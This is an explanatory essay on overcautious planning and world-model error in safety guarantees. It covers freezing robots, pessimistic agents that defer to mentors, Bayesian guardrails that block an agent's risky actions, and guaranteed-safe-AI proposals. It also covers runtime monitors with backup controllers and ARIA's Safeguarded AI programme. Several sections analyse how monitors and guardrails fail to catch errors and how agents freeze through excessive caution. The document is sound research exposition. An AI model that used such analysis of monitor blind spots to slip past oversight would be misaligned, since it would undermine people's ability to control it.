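Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its planner classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe, although a safe path usually exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists worst-case reasoning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

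Planning further ahead can make the problem worse, because the regions people might occupy grow with time. In *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot predicts people's movements four seconds ahead. A longer horizon could shrink the safe region until the software finds no solution, and a shorter one might leave the robot too little time to react.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) reports a simulation in which a robot had to map its surroundings while working out its own position. At one point, the planner rejected every action, even staying put, because the robot might already have been in an unsafe position.

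Shrinking the uncertainty set doesn't always stop a planner from freezing. Trautman argues that planners freeze in crowds because they leave out cooperation, and that uncertainty about each person's movements has little to do with it. People in a crowd make room for each other, so a planner that treats them as obstacles on fixed courses finds no gap, even if it predicts those courses precisely. In Trautman's tests in a busy dining hall at Caltech, modeling cooperation improved both safety and progress. The cooperative planner performed about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square meter, while a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

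### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that is deliberately cautious but can ask for help when caution leaves it with nothing to do. Unlike a robust Markov decision process, the agent doesn't need a list of the world's possible states. It starts with a countable collection of world models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. At each step it does the following:

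1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models, where value means expected discounted reward on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

The following example has four models and two possible policies.

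| Model | Weight | Value of something new | Value of something familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers models 1 and 2 and tries something new, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. With β = 0.98, it also considers model 3 and keeps to what is familiar. With β = 0.995, it considers all four models, and both policies have a worst-case value of zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer either, so it defers to the mentor.

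The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20 percent.

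The first main theorem shows that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. A wrong model either loses its weight because it predicts badly or comes to match the true model's predictions, so the models the agent considers eventually make the same predictions. As long as the mentor's policy seems much better, the agent keeps asking and so gets the evidence it needs to evaluate that policy.

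The second theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough for the models to detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, and only the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their weights, c, never changes. While the agent is considering this model, any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If w is the initial weight of the true model, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

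(1 − β)/(cw).

This can require extreme pessimism. With w = 1 percent and c = 1/1,000, keeping the risk to 5 percent requires a β of 99.99995 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, which would raise w, the weight of the true model, before the agent takes over. If w rose to 50 percent, a β of 99.9975 percent would be enough.

The theorem applies to harmful and harmless events alike, so the agent is as reluctant to make a useful discovery by a method nobody has tried as it is to cause a disaster. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among things the mentor already does. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to pick heads or tails, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. They prove that the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

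Both theorems assume that the true world is one of the agent's models. A large enough collection of models makes this plausible, but no real computer could update the weights on all of them. The agent is also guaranteed to match the mentor only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that general worlds can contain traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot recover from, and that these rule out the usual bounds on how much an agent loses while learning.

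### A harm bound and exploding bandits

A similar set of models can check the actions of another system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that pursues no goals of its own. It estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had already derived a bound for such a guardrail.

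The guardrail ranks theories of the world by their posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. In the table above, α = 0.05 keeps models 1 and 2, while α = 0.005 keeps all four. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory it kept assigns to the proposed action.

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action. The proof relies on the fact, also used by Cohen and Hutter, that the probability of the true theory's weight ever falling below δ times its initial value is at most δ. If the weight doesn't fall that far, it stays above α. Since all the weights add up to 1, the true theory always passes the test for staying in the set.

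For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. With enough data, this theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

They tested both rules in a game with ten actions, or arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories of which ones count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

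An episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent chooses arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards, and the guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C. If it blocks every arm, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared their two rules with a guardrail that averages the harm probability over all theories and one that is given the true theory.

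With α close to 1, the guardrail based on the main bound rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent sometimes collected more reward as a result, but at C = 0.1 so many explosions happened early that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were low, even when C was larger. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to the averaging guardrail's. The simpler rule was about as cautious as a low α, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

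Even the cheating guardrail, which had perfect knowledge, had a high death rate when C was too high, at 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

The formal guarantee applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. At the first step, all the theories have equal weight and the guardrail keeps every one, including, for each arm, the theory in which all of that arm's features count. The threshold is about 4.1, so under that theory an arm with three features has a 13 percent risk of an explosion, and at C = 0.1 the guardrail blocks it. It allows only arms with two features or fewer. About 57 percent of episodes have no such arm and end before the agent does anything.

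Guardrails with larger values of α overestimated harm more often than the bound requires, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When the true probability of an explosion was 50 percent, they usually underestimated it.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, no record of past behavior can refute a theory that disaster follows the first use of a new medicine. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. In the game, stopping only forfeits reward, so the experiment doesn't cover situations where blocking every action is dangerous.

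### Asking for help

A mentor is useful only if the agent can eventually stop asking. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and tries to keep the product of these chances high. Small risks add up, since an agent with a 99.99 percent chance at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

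"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the paper gives an algorithm that asks less and less often and eventually avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.

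*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea. The agent acts by itself when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor for help. It learns about safety only from the mentor's answers, because it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

These designs default to the mentor's action, so the mentor has to be safe and available in time. A person can review a proposed drug trial over several weeks, but can't review a steering decision that a car must make within half a second. Copying the mentor also doesn't help with tasks the mentor can't do safely.

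### Setting a target that inaction misses

Robust satisficing starts with an acceptable level of performance and looks for the decision that protects it best. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, describe a version in which the decision maker sets a target τ for the expected reward and minimizes a number κ, called the fragility, subject to

τ − E_P[f(x, Z)] ≤ κ × (distance from P to P̂) for every distribution P.

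Here f is the reward, Z stands for the uncertain numbers and P̂ is the distribution estimated from data. If the estimate is exactly right, the distance is zero and the decision must meet the target in full. Otherwise, the shortfall can grow by at most κ per unit of distance. The decision maker doesn't have to choose a radius.

Suppose there are three options, and the table gives their lowest expected reward for errors up to a given size.

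| Largest error | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 8 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −400 | −20 | 0 |

Plan A loses 50 for each unit of error, and plan B loses 10. A robust optimizer with a radius of 10 does nothing. Robust satisficing with a target of 70 rules out doing nothing, because that earns 0 even when the estimate is correct. If errors can be arbitrarily large, plan A has a fragility of 50 and plan B has a fragility of 10, so robust satisficing selects plan B.

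*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also describes a version that selects the decision that still meets the target under the largest error, as info-gap analysis does. The largest such error is 0.6 for plan A and 1 for plan B, so this version selects B too.

The target has to be achievable. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) shows that, for the problems it covers, a solution exists for every target less demanding than the nominal optimum. Such a solution may not exist when losses grow faster than linearly with the error. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, give an example with squared distances and an unlimited range of outcomes in which no finite κ is enough. Sim and colleagues suggest setting the target to the best reward on the sample minus a multiple of its standard error, so that the target approaches that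 reward as data accumulate.

Kurtz and van Parys also prove that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, at least one satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for some radius. Plan B, for example, is the robust choice for any radius between 0.5 and 8. Satisficing therefore lets the user choose a target, which may be easier to judge than a radius, but it doesn't provide a new kind of protection in these cases.

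Their own method is for machine-learning predictions that are usually accurate but have only very weak guarantees. An uncertainty set large enough to cover every error the guarantee allows would make an ordinary robust formulation practically useless. They compare each decision with the best robust decision for every possible radius of the set, and in the simplest version they minimize the largest gap. If errors can be as large as 10, doing nothing can fall 100 short of the best robust plan and plan A can fall 400 short, while plan B never falls more than 20 short, so the method selects plan B.

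If the error is 10, however, plan B loses 20, while doing nothing loses nothing. That loss may be acceptable in an investment, but not if a negative reward means that somebody dies. A performance target makes sense when inaction is unacceptable, or when missing the target is much less serious than breaking a safety limit. When safety is a hard constraint, meeting the target doesn't make an unsafe plan safe, and there may be no plan that satisfies both.

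### Learning enough to shrink the set

New data can rule out the models that made a system overcautious, but inaction often produces no useful data. Heaters that are switched off draw 0 kW whatever their coefficients are, so their power readings can't help estimate those coefficients. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a related failure called exploration paralysis, in which a robot whose penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high stays in the area it has already mapped, even as its battery runs down. The robot never collects the observations that would reduce its uncertainty.

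A small test can break this cycle. Suppose the operator believes that the heaters' coefficients could be as high as 10. A total output of 10 is then safe, since it draws at most 100 kW. If the meter reads 10 kW, the average coefficient must be 1, and the operator can raise the common output until the total reaches 100, the full nominal output.

This works because the heaters' draw is proportional to their output and their coefficients stay the same. If the coefficients rose at higher output, the small test would not reveal it, and the operator would have to increase the output in steps. Some actions have no small version. For example, releasing a self-replicating organism in a small area may be as irreversible as releasing it everywhere. *The Irrational Machine* mentions that robots are commonly rewarded for gaining information to get them to explore, but such a reward is safe only if the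 robot can recover from what it finds.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

An absolute limit on harm can rule out every option when the situation is already dangerous. Suppose the probability of harm is 5 percent if a hospital's heating stays off and 2 percent if an AI system runs it. If the limit is 1 percent, neither option is allowed, even though letting the system run the heating is safer.

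A relative limit avoids this. Safeguarded AI is a research programme of ARIA, a British government funding agency, and its May 2026 thesis by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives as an example of a specification an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If h(x, u) is the probability of harm from decision x under model u, one way to write this is

h(x, u) − h(0, u) ≤ ε for every u in U.

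Doing nothing always satisfies this constraint, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Running the heating also satisfies it, because heating lowers the probability of harm by 3 percentage points.

The comparison has to use the same model for both options. Suppose that in cold weather the risk is 6 percent with a machine running and 5 percent with it off, and that in mild weather it is 1 percent with the machine running and 0 percent with it off. Running the machine then adds 1 percentage point in either weather. Comparing the risk of running it in cold weather with the risk of leaving it off in mild weather would give an increase of 6 points, which can't happen because the weather is the same whether or not the machine runs.

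A relative limit keeps the feasible set from being empty but can still exclude every useful decision. If the set of models grows to include one in which the heating starts a fire and leaving it off is harmless, the constraint rules out running the heating, just as an absolute limit would. Doing nothing remains feasible in every model, including those in which it is very dangerous. The specification therefore needs an objective that favors helpful action and a set of models that leaves out the most far-fetched ways action could go wrong.

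Small risks can also accumulate. If a system takes 1,000 actions and each adds an independent 0.1 percent risk of harm, the probability of at least one harm is about 63 percent. A limit on the risk of the whole plan would rule this out even where a limit on each action would allow it.

What "doing nothing" means also depends on who is in control. A system that advises a driver can stay silent. One that is already driving at high speed would crash if it released the controls, so its default has to be an action, such as slowing down and pulling over. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behavior. The backup must then be safe in every state from which it might have to take over, and the evidence for that also comes from a world model.

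## Whether guaranteed safe AI can absorb world-model error, 2022 to 2026

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only if a proof or a numerical bound shows that its behavior is acceptable. Like a backup controller, such a system is only as reliable as the model used to show that it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces evidence that other people can check.

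In the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value from 0 to 1, such as the lowest probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the value is in a permitted range, such as 0.999 or higher.

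This world model has the same structure as a robust Markov decision process, so its worst case can also combine assumptions that cannot be true together, such as a westward current on the supply boat's way out and an eastward one on its way back. The modeler can prevent this by making the direction of the current part of the state. Each leg then has a single probability of success, only the starting state is unknown, and sailing is correctly worth 54.

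### Containing every real outcome

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overapproximate these effects conservatively, meaning that it allows every outcome that can happen and perhaps some that can't. The matching condition in robust optimization is that the true data lie in the uncertainty set. If the model allows everything that can happen, a plan that is safe in every case it allows is safe in reality.

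Overapproximation can absorb some structural errors. In the earlier pump example, new pumps fail in 1 percent of months and old ones in 19 percent, but the model doesn't record age. A set that allows any rate from 1 to 19 percent each month is still valid for all the pumps, but it makes the analysis more cautious. In the worst case, a pump has a 92 percent chance of failing within a year, while the actual chance for a pump that stays in the new category is 11 percent.

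Someone still had to know that the rate could reach 19 percent. The definition requires overapproximation only where it is feasible, so a system can qualify as guaranteed safe even if its model leaves out a real danger.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if people succeeded in building them. The table's last column adds a way each kind could still mislead.

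| Level | World model | A remaining source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nobody has written the assumptions down |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Nobody can inspect it for missing mechanisms |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | The human models may lack the same mechanism |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts may not know of the mechanism |
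| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The starting conditions may be wrong |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Few useful specifications can meet this standard |

The danger at level 1 is the optimizer's curse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that a learned model's errors can build up over an imagined sequence of actions, and that a planner can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot's internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the plan may leave too little time to stop. They also note that a model can retain all it needs to predict rewards and still drop a fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. High predictive accuracy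 therefore doesn't establish safety.

At level 4, a sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every step the detailed system can take. The pump model with rates from 1 to 19 percent is a sound abstraction of a model that includes age. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. People would have to infer those facts from data.

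Level 5 suits properties that concern only a program's inputs and outputs. For example, proving that a program sorts every list correctly requires no model of the outside world beyond the assumption that the hardware runs the program properly. Proving that nobody gets hurt does require a world model, because that claim is about outcomes in the world.

### People as a set of possible behaviors

An accurate and understandable model of human behavior would itself be an AI with general intelligence, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that lists a set of possible behaviors for each person instead of predicting people in detail. The verifier then checks the specification for every combination of behaviors. Ten people with three possible behaviors each give 59,049 combinations.

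Suppose a robot needs 1.5 seconds to pass someone in a corridor. If the uncertainty set includes sideways movement at up to 2 meters per second, the robot needs a gap of 3 meters, so it has to wait in a corridor 2.5 meters wide. If the set includes only speeds up to 1 meter per second, a gap of 1.5 meters is enough, but the guarantee no longer covers a person who suddenly runs. The calculation uses no probabilities, so records showing that people almost never run help only if the modeler uses them to justify the smaller set.

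### Worst-case expectations and infra-Bayesianism

Philosophers and statisticians use the term "imprecise probability" for describing uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of a single one. The value of a decision is then its worst expected reward over the set, as in distributionally robust optimization.

Infra-Bayesianism, associated with Vanessa Kosoy, is a theory of learning and planning based on such worst-case expectations. It was part of the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple's 2022 plan to build a detailed simulation of the world and verify an AI system inside it. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain the theory's role with the example of a financial model that describes ordinary price movements but cannot assign a probability to a rare crash.

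Suppose a fund earns 5 in an ordinary year and loses 60 in a crash, while cash always earns 1. If the probability of a crash is at most 5 percent, the fund's worst expected return is 1.75, so the fund is better. If the probability can be as high as 10 percent, the worst expected return is −1.5 and cash is better. The choice depends on the upper limit on the probability, which the theory doesn't provide.

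Kolly and Segerie make the same point about the whole plan. It needs a set of world models large enough that reality is not too far from one of them, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. For example, a set of probabilities for crashes doesn't include the possibility that the exchange closes and traps the investor's money. They also knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, so it was unclear whether anyone could compute one as large as the plan required.

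### A small chance of error at every step

Model uncertainty can also weaken the guarantee itself instead of enlarging the set. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy provably meets the specification according to the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

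With a 0.1 percent chance of model error per step, the proof can guarantee only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of safety over 1,000 steps. The actual chance may be higher, since many model errors are harmless. Lowering the chance of error per step to 0.01 percent raises the guarantee to 90 percent, and lowering it to 0.001 percent raises it to 99 percent.

The formula assumes that the risk of error is 0.1 percent at every step, whatever has happened so far, as long as the model has been right. If 0.1 percent is only the average risk at each step, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would be zero. If instead the model is either right throughout or wrong throughout, with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the guarantee is 99.9 percent however long the run lasts. A missing mechanism often fits this last case, because it is missing from the beginning,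 and the hard part is then justifying the 0.1 percent.

Testing can justify a bound on the world model's error only for conditions like those in the tests. If the model makes no errors in about 3,000 independent steps, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.001 percent requires about 300,000 steps without an error. An AI system that searches for better plans will tend to leave the tested conditions.

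Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. In the example, the guarantee is still 90 percent after 100 steps. But ten approvals in a row cover 1,000 steps, and the overall guarantee is again 37 percent unless people use the breaks between approvals to find and correct errors in the model.

### Whether the world is too complex to model

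Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world, or measure its current state, well enough to support strong guarantees about physical events. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe. He says that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that a proof of safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

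A narrower specification avoids much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing an order with a list of forbidden sequences requires a model of the machine but not of the human body, though the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The objection still applies to another system they describe, which rejects any sequence that could help to produce substances harmful to health, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

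Even a perfect model can fail when data about the starting state is missing. Suppose a small error in an object's position doubles every second. An initial error of 1 millimeter grows to about 1 meter after ten seconds and 1 kilometer after twenty, and halving the initial error delays this growth by only one second. A set-valued model stays correct by allowing every possible position, but it soon allows so many that no useful action is provably safe. In ARIA's original thesis, written in 2024, Dalrymple therefore looked for applications that scientists already understand in principle and that are not too sensitive to initial conditions.

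Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could understand or audit them. An AI can also do serious damage by acting confidently on a bad model.

### Whether the problem has only moved

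Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because the developer now has to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be serious. Hatfield-Dodds still supports formal verification as one method among several.

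Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because the operator who assumes that the heaters' errors are independent has to write that down, and an electrician can then object that the heaters all share a power supply. With testing alone, the same assumption might stay hidden in the choice of test days. But a written assumption can still be false, and a long proof can make a doubtful one look more secure.

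They go further and say that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This claim is too strong if "the world" means everything the system might affect. An engineer can keep the heaters below 100 kW with a breaker, which requires a good model of the breaker but almost no knowledge of the heaters. Threat modeling complements formal verification here because it can identify a simple part worth verifying.

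Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the guarantee can reflect uncertainty about the model. The error formula does this, but it also shows how weak such a guarantee can become over a long run. They therefore add monitors that check for errors while the system is operating.

### Whether a monitor would notice in time

A runtime monitor compares new observations with the world model's predictions and hands control to a backup if they disagree. The original thesis proposed checking the particular claims used in the safety proof, and Ammann describes monitoring as an additional layer of defense. If a monitor catches 90 percent of model errors before they matter, a 0.1 percent error rate per step effectively becomes 0.01 percent, and the guarantee after 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. It is difficult to show that a monitor would catch 90 percent of errors that nobody has anticipated.

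Gradual errors are the easiest to catch. Suppose the heaters run at a total output of 91.1, and wear raises each heater's coefficient, which starts at 1, by 0.001 per minute. A monitor set to sound an alarm at an average coefficient of 1.05 goes off after 50 minutes. The heaters exceed the 100 kW limit after about 98 minutes, so the operator has about 48 minutes to act. But if a voltage fault raises every coefficient to 1.1 at once, the first unusual reading is 100.2 kW, which is already over the limit.

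Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model predicts a failure in 1 percent of steps and the true rate is 2 percent. A standard sequential test with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever giving a false alarm needs about 1,800 steps on average to detect the difference, and by then about 35 failures have happened. This may be acceptable if a failure is a late delivery, but if a failure could be a catastrophe, the warning has to come before the first one.

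Some structural errors produce no such warning. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until an unprecedented event, so no monitor can tell the two apart beforehand. A monitor can also miss a change in something its sensors don't measure.

Even a timely alarm helps only if the backup works in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Suppose a car travels at 30 meters per second and can brake at 6 meters per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 75 meters to stop. If ice cuts the braking rate to 1.5, it needs 300 meters, but a world model that leaves out ice still predicts 75. A monitor may detect the skid immediately, but a backup that relies on the original braking rate will fail along with the main controller.

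In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This restricts the main controller, which must never enter a state from which the backup couldn't recover. If the car's sensors reach only 75 meters ahead and the backup assumes the road may be icy, the car can never exceed 15 meters per second, even on a dry road. Monitoring can raise this limit only if it detects ice before the car reaches it.

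### ARIA's change of course

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Under its original thesis, people and advanced AI models would together build a "gatekeeper" that let an AI system act only within verified limits. The programme would demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. A successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies to use advanced AI only under such guarantees.

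In 2025, ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning research that the gatekeeper needed, with applications due on October 1 (ARIA, 2025). It canceled the grant soon afterward. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director.

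The May 2026 thesis moved the £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's May 20 call for proposals offered £20 million for this work. By October the programme's website listed eight projects, whose targets included code used on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents.

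Since the change, the programme's main demonstrations no longer test whether the approach works for systems such as power grids or supply chains. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so the change is not evidence that world models of those systems had failed.

The new field needs a much smaller world model. The call covers "pure cyber" attacks, in which an attacker only sends data to a computer. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, physical side channels, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. By the call's estimate, pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the global cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks outside the model.

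Even within these limits, ARIA tests software after it has been verified. An independent team spends one week of each eight-week cycle trying to break into it, because the specification may be incomplete or the list of possible attacks may omit a real one. These attempts test whether the model matches the world, which the proof assumes.

### What cheaper proofs change

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann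 Hypothesis* (2026).

A small, separate program checks any such proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds it. Verification could then take far less labor. According to the call for proposals, it took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel of 9,300 lines of code. If AI does most of this work, developers can verify larger systems, check a plan against many rival world models instead of one, and replace loose bounds with tighter ones, which make a plan less cautious without making it less safe.

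A correct proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis because it is a statement about numbers, but a safety theorem has the form "if the world behaves as the model allows, the plan is safe." For the heaters under full protection, the theorem is that the draw stays within 100 kW if every coefficient is at most 1.2. The proof takes one line, but no proof can show that the coefficients really are at most 1.2. Only measurements and knowledge of the heaters can support that. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

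Proofs can connect one model to another, for example by showing that a simple model of a circuit is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. Engineers then rely on the assumption that the detailed model is accurate, for which they may have better evidence. AI systems can also help examine assumptions by looking for cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

Errors in the world model also matter more as search becomes more capable. Suppose 1 percent of the plans that an AI considers are safe, and the verifier approves only plans that come with a valid proof. It approves all of the safe plans and, because of a gap in the world model, 0.1 percent of the unsafe ones, so about 9 percent of the approved plans are unsafe. If the AI pursues a harder goal for which only 0.01 percent of plans are safe, the same gap makes about 91 percent of the approved plans unsafe.

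### A firewall and a water shortage

A firewall is close to the ideal case for guaranteed safe AI. An attacker can send it any sequence of bits, so a model that allows every sequence overapproximates the attacker without predicting human behavior. The firewall is still useful under such a broad model because it can reject forbidden messages, whoever sent them, and pass on permitted ones. The main remaining uncertainties, both of which engineers can investigate, are whether the hardware runs the verified program correctly and whether the rules forbid the right messages.

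Suppose an AI system advises a city on whether to announce a possible water shortage. An announcement may lead people to save water or to hoard it. Silence may prevent hoarding, or rumors may cause it anyway. If the model allows every reaction, each option leads to a shortage in some case, and neither is provably safe. To recommend either one, the system has to assume a smaller set of reactions, so the guarantee depends on a prediction about how people will react. Listing people's possible behaviors therefore works well only when the system can meet its specification whatever they do.

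Many uses of AI are closer to the second case. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model meant to block harmful actions must cover the social world as well as the physical one, because unforeseen consequences occur in both. People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier tests. Changes in the AI itself can also undermine earlier safety results. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no general algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe after it modifies itself.

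Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strong models of a system's engineered parts with weaker models of its social effects. The weaker model limits the guarantee for the whole system. If a model of a city's pumps and pipes has a 99.99 percent chance of being right, and a model of its residents has a 90 percent chance, a safety proof that relies on both supports a guarantee of no more than 90 percent. Improving the model of the pumps and pipes would barely raise that figure.
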